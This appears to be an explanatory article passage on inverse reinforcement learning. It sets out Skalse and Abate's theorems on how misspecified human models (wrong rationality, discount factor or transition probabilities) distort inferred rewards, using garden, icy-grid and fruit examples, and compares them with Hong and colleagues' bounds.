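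A person with the plain reward enjoys every step that ends in the garden, while one with the arrival reward enjoys getting there, hates leaving, and otherwise doesn't care where they are. They behave identically because, under all three reward functions, choosing the garden is worth exactly 1 point more than choosing the kitchen, whichever room the person is in. With the arrival reward, for example, leaving the garden loses 10 points, and the 10 points for coming back a step later are worth only 9. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 therefore chooses the garden 73% of the time in every case.

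The three reward functions differ by potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the rewards as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The kitchen has a potential of 0 in every case, and the garden has a potential of 0, 10 or 200. The person loses whatever they gain by entering the garden, either when they leave or gradually while they stay. From a given starting room, shaping therefore changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount.

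Two other changes also preserve the comparison between policies. The first multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. The second, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of a single action without changing the average. For example, if a step on ice succeeds 90% of the time, giving 1 point for success and 0 for slipping averages 0.9 points per attempt, as does giving 0 for success and 9 for slipping.

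Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. They treat such reward functions as equivalent. They also use a weaker standard, which requires only that two reward functions have the same best policies. On the café grid, puddle penalties of 2 and 200 meet the weaker standard, because both make the dry route best. They don't meet the stronger one, because walking through the puddle to the café beats standing still if the penalty is 2 but not if it is 200.

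If a person is Boltzmann-rational, their policy determines their reward function up to shaping and redistribution. A robot with the correct model therefore learns the right ranking of policies, even though it can't tell the three garden rewards apart.

### A definition of robustness

Write f(R) for the policy that the robot's human model predicts for someone with reward function R, and g(R) for the policy such a person really follows. With unlimited data, the robot settles on some reward function that explains what it saw, so f(inferred reward) = g(true reward). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold, where R₁ ≡ R₂ means that the two reward functions are equivalent:

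1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂. Whatever the robot infers from the person's real behaviour is equivalent to the truth.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂. The robot would also have been right if its model had been correct.
3. Every policy that g produces is one that f can produce, so the person never does anything the robot considers impossible.
4. f and g are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

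The second condition excludes models that work only by luck, when the person's errors happen to avoid the model's blind spots.

Skalse and Abate derive a simple test from this definition. If the second condition holds, f is robust to g exactly when a person with reward function R always behaves as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward function. In symbols, g(R) = f(t(R)), where t replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. If f is robust to g, we can let t(R) be whatever the robot infers from g(R), since the first condition makes this equivalent to R. Conversely, if such a t exists, the robot infers something equivalent to t(R), and therefore to R.

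### What the three standard models tolerate

Applied to the three most common human models, the test gives these results:

| Robot's model | Errors that leave the ranking of policies correct | Errors that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any error, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
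| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | No simple description |

The optimal model fails the stronger standard even when it is correct, because there are finitely many sets of best actions but infinitely many ways to rank the policies. It meets the weaker standard when the person takes all the best actions and no others, but it tolerates no departure from this behaviour. The model predicts a different set of actions for each group of reward functions with the same best policies, so if the person takes any other set, their reward function appears to belong to the wrong group.

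The proof for the Boltzmann model and the ranking of policies is short. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × A), where the advantage A is the action's value minus the value of the best action.

1. By the test above, the errors that the model tolerates are those that amount to replacing R with an equivalent reward function.
2. Every equivalent reward function comes from shaping, redistribution and multiplying by a positive number c.
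3. Shaping and redistribution leave all advantages unchanged, and multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the advantages by c.
4. The person therefore picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βc × A), which is Boltzmann rationality with βc in place of β.

The value of c can vary with the reward function, so the person can be more careful when pursuing some goals than others, but it can't vary with the state. If someone is more careful near a cliff than elsewhere, a robot that assumes the same β everywhere may rank policies incorrectly, though it will still find the best ones.

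The same rescaling protected Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robots from a wrong β. The proof assumes unlimited data and rewards of any size, so it doesn't conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that their robots did worse when β was set too high.

By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of noise, including noise that doesn't follow the exponential formula. If a person takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, the robot still learns the best policy. The model can't tolerate a person whose most common choice is wrong, such as the walker on the café grid who plans only three steps ahead and goes through the puddle. This gives a precise boundary between noise and systematic bias, because a bias is harmless to the best policy as long as it never changes which action the person takes most often.

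A person who follows the maximum causal entropy model can cross this boundary. The model is closely related to Boltzmann rationality but not interchangeable with it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a traveller who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with connections, because missing a connection would cause serious trouble. Similarly, suppose one action leads to a square with two equally good next steps, each worth 0, and another leads to a square with one step worth 0.5 and one that is disastrous. Without discounting, the second action is better by 0.5. But a person who gives randomness a weight of 1 gets a bonus of log 2 ≈ 0.69 for keeping two options open, so they take the first action 55% of the time. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that the first action is better.

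### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

The model also contains a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities, and Skalse and Abate show that inference tolerates errors in these much less. If either is wrong by any amount, the robot can't be sure of learning even the best policy.

The garden example shows how this happens. Suppose the person has the extreme reward and a discount factor of 0.9, so they choose the garden 73% of the time. The robot assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and considers the exact negative of the extreme reward, under which entering the garden loses 181 points, each further step there gains 19, and leaving gains 200. If the person enters and leaves one step later, the 200 points are worth 182 at the robot's discount factor, for a net gain of 1, but only 180 at the person's, for a net loss of 1. Under the negated reward, the robot therefore calculates that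 the garden is 1 point better than the kitchen and predicts that the person chooses it 73% of the time. This matches the person's behavior exactly, so the robot may infer the opposite of what the person wants.

The same trick works in any environment where the person's actions influence what happens. It also works for any human model that potential shaping doesn't affect, which includes all three standard models and probably any other based on exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate found this surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily and it is hard to work out afterwards which one a person used.

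For transition probabilities, redistribution plays the role of shaping. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a person walks on an icy grid where each step goes straight ahead or to either diagonal, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for any movement to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for the left. On ice, a step to the right averages 1 point under both, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 are both 1. Under both, steps to the left average −1 and steps up or down average 0, so the person's behaviour can't reveal which reward function they have. But a robot that thinks every step goes straight ahead has to choose between them, because without the ice one rewards stepping right and the other rewards stepping left.

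How worrying this is depends on which reward functions the robot has to consider. Reversing a preference of 1 point with an error of 0.01 in the discount factor required rewards of almost 200 points, and an error of 0.001 would require almost 2,000. If the robot knew that every step in the garden example was worth between −20 and 20 points, the error of 0.01 could change its estimate of the garden's advantage by only about 0.2 points. If it knew that the reward depended only on the room where the person ended up, the error would have no effect, because the garden's advantage would be the difference between the two rooms' rewards whatever the discount factor.

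Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards can remove the counterexamples. They mention reward functions that reward a single transition, for which the best policy doesn't depend on the discount factor. But the restriction has to be true. A person who values arriving somewhere but not being there wouldn't satisfy the second restriction on the garden.

### Moving to a new environment

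Even with a correct model of the human, a robot can go wrong if it uses the inferred reward under different conditions. On the icy grid, a robot that models the ice correctly still can't tell the two reward functions apart. If it later has to act on dry ground, the best direction under one is the opposite of the best direction under the other. The same problem can arise in the garden example if the robot has the right discount factor for the person but plans with a slightly different one.

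Events that never happened during the demonstrations are a particular problem for reward inference. Suppose the garden door opened every time the robot saw the person push it. The demonstrations then give no evidence about the reward for pushing the door and finding it stuck, so a reward function that gives 1,000 points for this fits them as well as one that gives none. In a house with a sticky door, a robot with the first reward function would keep pushing the door to collect the points.

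Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee even the optimal policy after a change in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, though a change in where the person starts does no harm. The 2024 synthesis likewise concludes that, in practice, the ambiguity that remains under a correct model doesn't matter as long as the robot uses the reward in the environment where it learned it.

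This is a problem for the usual argument for reward inference, which is that a reward function, unlike a copied policy, still applies when circumstances change. As with the discount factor, the robot needs some outside knowledge about what the reward can depend on.

### How far apart two reward functions are

The 2023 definition doesn't separate a small error from a disastrous one, because two reward functions are either equivalent or not. In 2024, Skalse and Abate replaced equivalence with a distance. The robot's model is ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. The second condition changes to match, and the others stay the same.

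They use a distance named STARC, which takes three steps to compute:

1. For each reward function, consider all the versions that differ by shaping and redistribution, and take the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).
2. Divide it by its length, so that scaling no longer matters.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between apples, bananas and cherries, worth 2, 1 and 0. In a task with a single state, the first step just subtracts the average, which gives 1, 0 and −1. The distances to some other reward functions are:

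| Apples, bananas, cherries | Distance from 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies alike, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance also bounds regret. If a robot switches to a policy that the inferred reward function ranks higher, the loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. The largest such loss is also at least another positive constant times the distance, so a large distance always means that some such switch would lose a lot of true reward. Any other distance with both bounds is equal to this one up to constant factors.

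Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between reward functions that are nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. By their formula, however, orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart, and two that aren't constant are 0.5 apart when the angle between them is 60°. In the second row of the table, for example, the person's favourite is still right, but the other two fruits have changed places.

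With this distance, the Boltzmann model is ε-robust to exactly those errors that make a person act as if they had a reward function at most ε from their real one. Skalse and Abate calculate that the reward can move by about ε times the length from the first step before it crosses this limit, but this seems to leave out the halving in the third step. For small ε, the correct figure is about 2ε times that length.

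### When a small change in behaviour reverses the answer

Skalse and Abate show when a human model that predicts every policy nearly right is guaranteed to yield a nearly right reward. This holds exactly when the model separates reward functions, meaning that any two more than ε apart lead to policies more than δ apart. If the robot then mistakes one policy for another within δ of it, the inferred reward will be off by at most ε.

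No continuous model does this for any ε below 1, however small δ is. (A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, as with Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.) The trouble comes from people whose preferences are weak compared with their noise. Suppose cherries are at eye level, which makes them seem 0.2 points better than they are, and the robot doesn't know this. The person has β = 1:

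| True value of apples, bananas, cherries | What the robot infers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.2 | 0.96 |

The placement of the cherries changes the second person's choices by less than five percentage points, but it almost completely reverses the inferred ranking.

Some people in the second row barely care about fruit and will not mind much if the robot gets it wrong. But a person who cares a great deal and pays little attention makes the same nearly random choices, because only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour.

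The theorem no longer applies if the robot knows a minimum and a maximum for the length of β times the reward, after subtracting any padding that doesn't affect the person's preferences. For a given environment and a Boltzmann-rational model, a small enough change in the policy then causes only a small error. The padding has to be subtracted because, as Skalse and Abate point out, a reward function can be long even when the person's preferences are weak. For example, adding 100 to the value of every fruit makes the reward function much longer but leaves the preferences as they were. The maximum is necessary because people with very strong preferences almost never make mistakes, so their policies again become hard to tell apart. A designer who can exclude nearly random behaviour can therefore still have a guarantee, although the theorem rules out one that covers everyone.

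The 2024 paper confirms the earlier results on wrong parameters and quantifies them. A wrong β causes an error of 0, however far off it is. A wrong discount factor or transition function, however close to the right one, can cause an error of at least 0.5, because the person's behaviour can be the same under some reward function and its negative. These two reward functions are a distance of 1 apart, so whatever the robot infers is at least 0.5 from one of them. In the garden example the error is 1. Skalse and Abate add that studies of how steeply people discount the future disagree widely, so a designer can't just look up the right value.

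### Why the bounds of Hong and colleagues can also hold

Hong and colleagues proved that if the robot has a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function, the reward error is at most a constant times the modelling error. Skalse and Abate proved that there is no limit of this kind. Both theorems are correct, because they make different assumptions:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
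|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A family with parameters, in which one member fits best | Any reward function, unless the designer restricts them |
| Condition on the robot's model | Strongly log-concave | Able to produce every policy the person might follow |
| Measure of reward error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Data in the robustness results | Limited or unlimited | Unlimited |

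The first two rows explain most of the conflict. If the robot considers any reward function in the garden example, it can go from the plain reward to the extreme one without changing the predicted 73%. The log probabilities are flat in that direction instead of curving downwards, so strong log-concavity fails and the bound doesn't apply.

The bound is reasonable again if the robot has only one unknown to infer. Suppose a person can have a snack worth 1 point now or a meal worth θ one step later. The true θ is 2 and the person's discount factor is 0.9, so the meal is worth 1.8 to them now. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 infers θ = 1.8/0.91 ≈ 1.98. The error in the discount factor is the same as in the garden example, but here it changes the inferred reward by about 1%.

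The choice of distance can also make inference look more or less tolerant of error. When the person with weak preferences gets the cherries wrong, the squared error is only 0.04, but the ranking is almost reversed. With a wrong β, the parameters can be badly wrong even though the ranking is entirely correct.

Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that, without extra conditions, a tiny modelling error can cause a very large reward error. Skalse and Abate likewise conclude from their results that reward inference is "highly sensitive" to misspecification. This is a fair description of what can happen, but a single bad pair of reward functions, however unlikely, is enough to violate their definition of robustness, and none of their theorems measures how often such pairs come up. To allow for this, they suggest that if the true reward function very probably belongs to some class, such as those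 with few non-zero rewards, and the robot always prefers explanations from that class, then it only needs to be robust within the class. Hong and colleagues' experiments, which had few unknowns, produced no disastrous reward errors.

Hong and colleagues' assumptions suit a robot that learns a few weights for features its designer has chosen and then does the same task in the same place. A car that learns how much a driver cares about speed and distance from other cars is close to this, if the list of features is complete and the driver's choices vary enough for the bound to be useful. Skalse and Abate's assumptions suit a robot that represents the reward with a large neural network, which can give almost any value to any step, or one that will use the reward in places where it never saw the person act. For such robots, they recommend examining the learned reward function before relying on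 it, combining demonstrations with other evidence about what people want, and planning in a way that allows for errors in the reward.

If the designer only wants the robot to copy a skilled person in a familiar setting, much of this matters less. The plain, arrival and extreme rewards all send the robot into the garden, so it makes no difference which one the person has.
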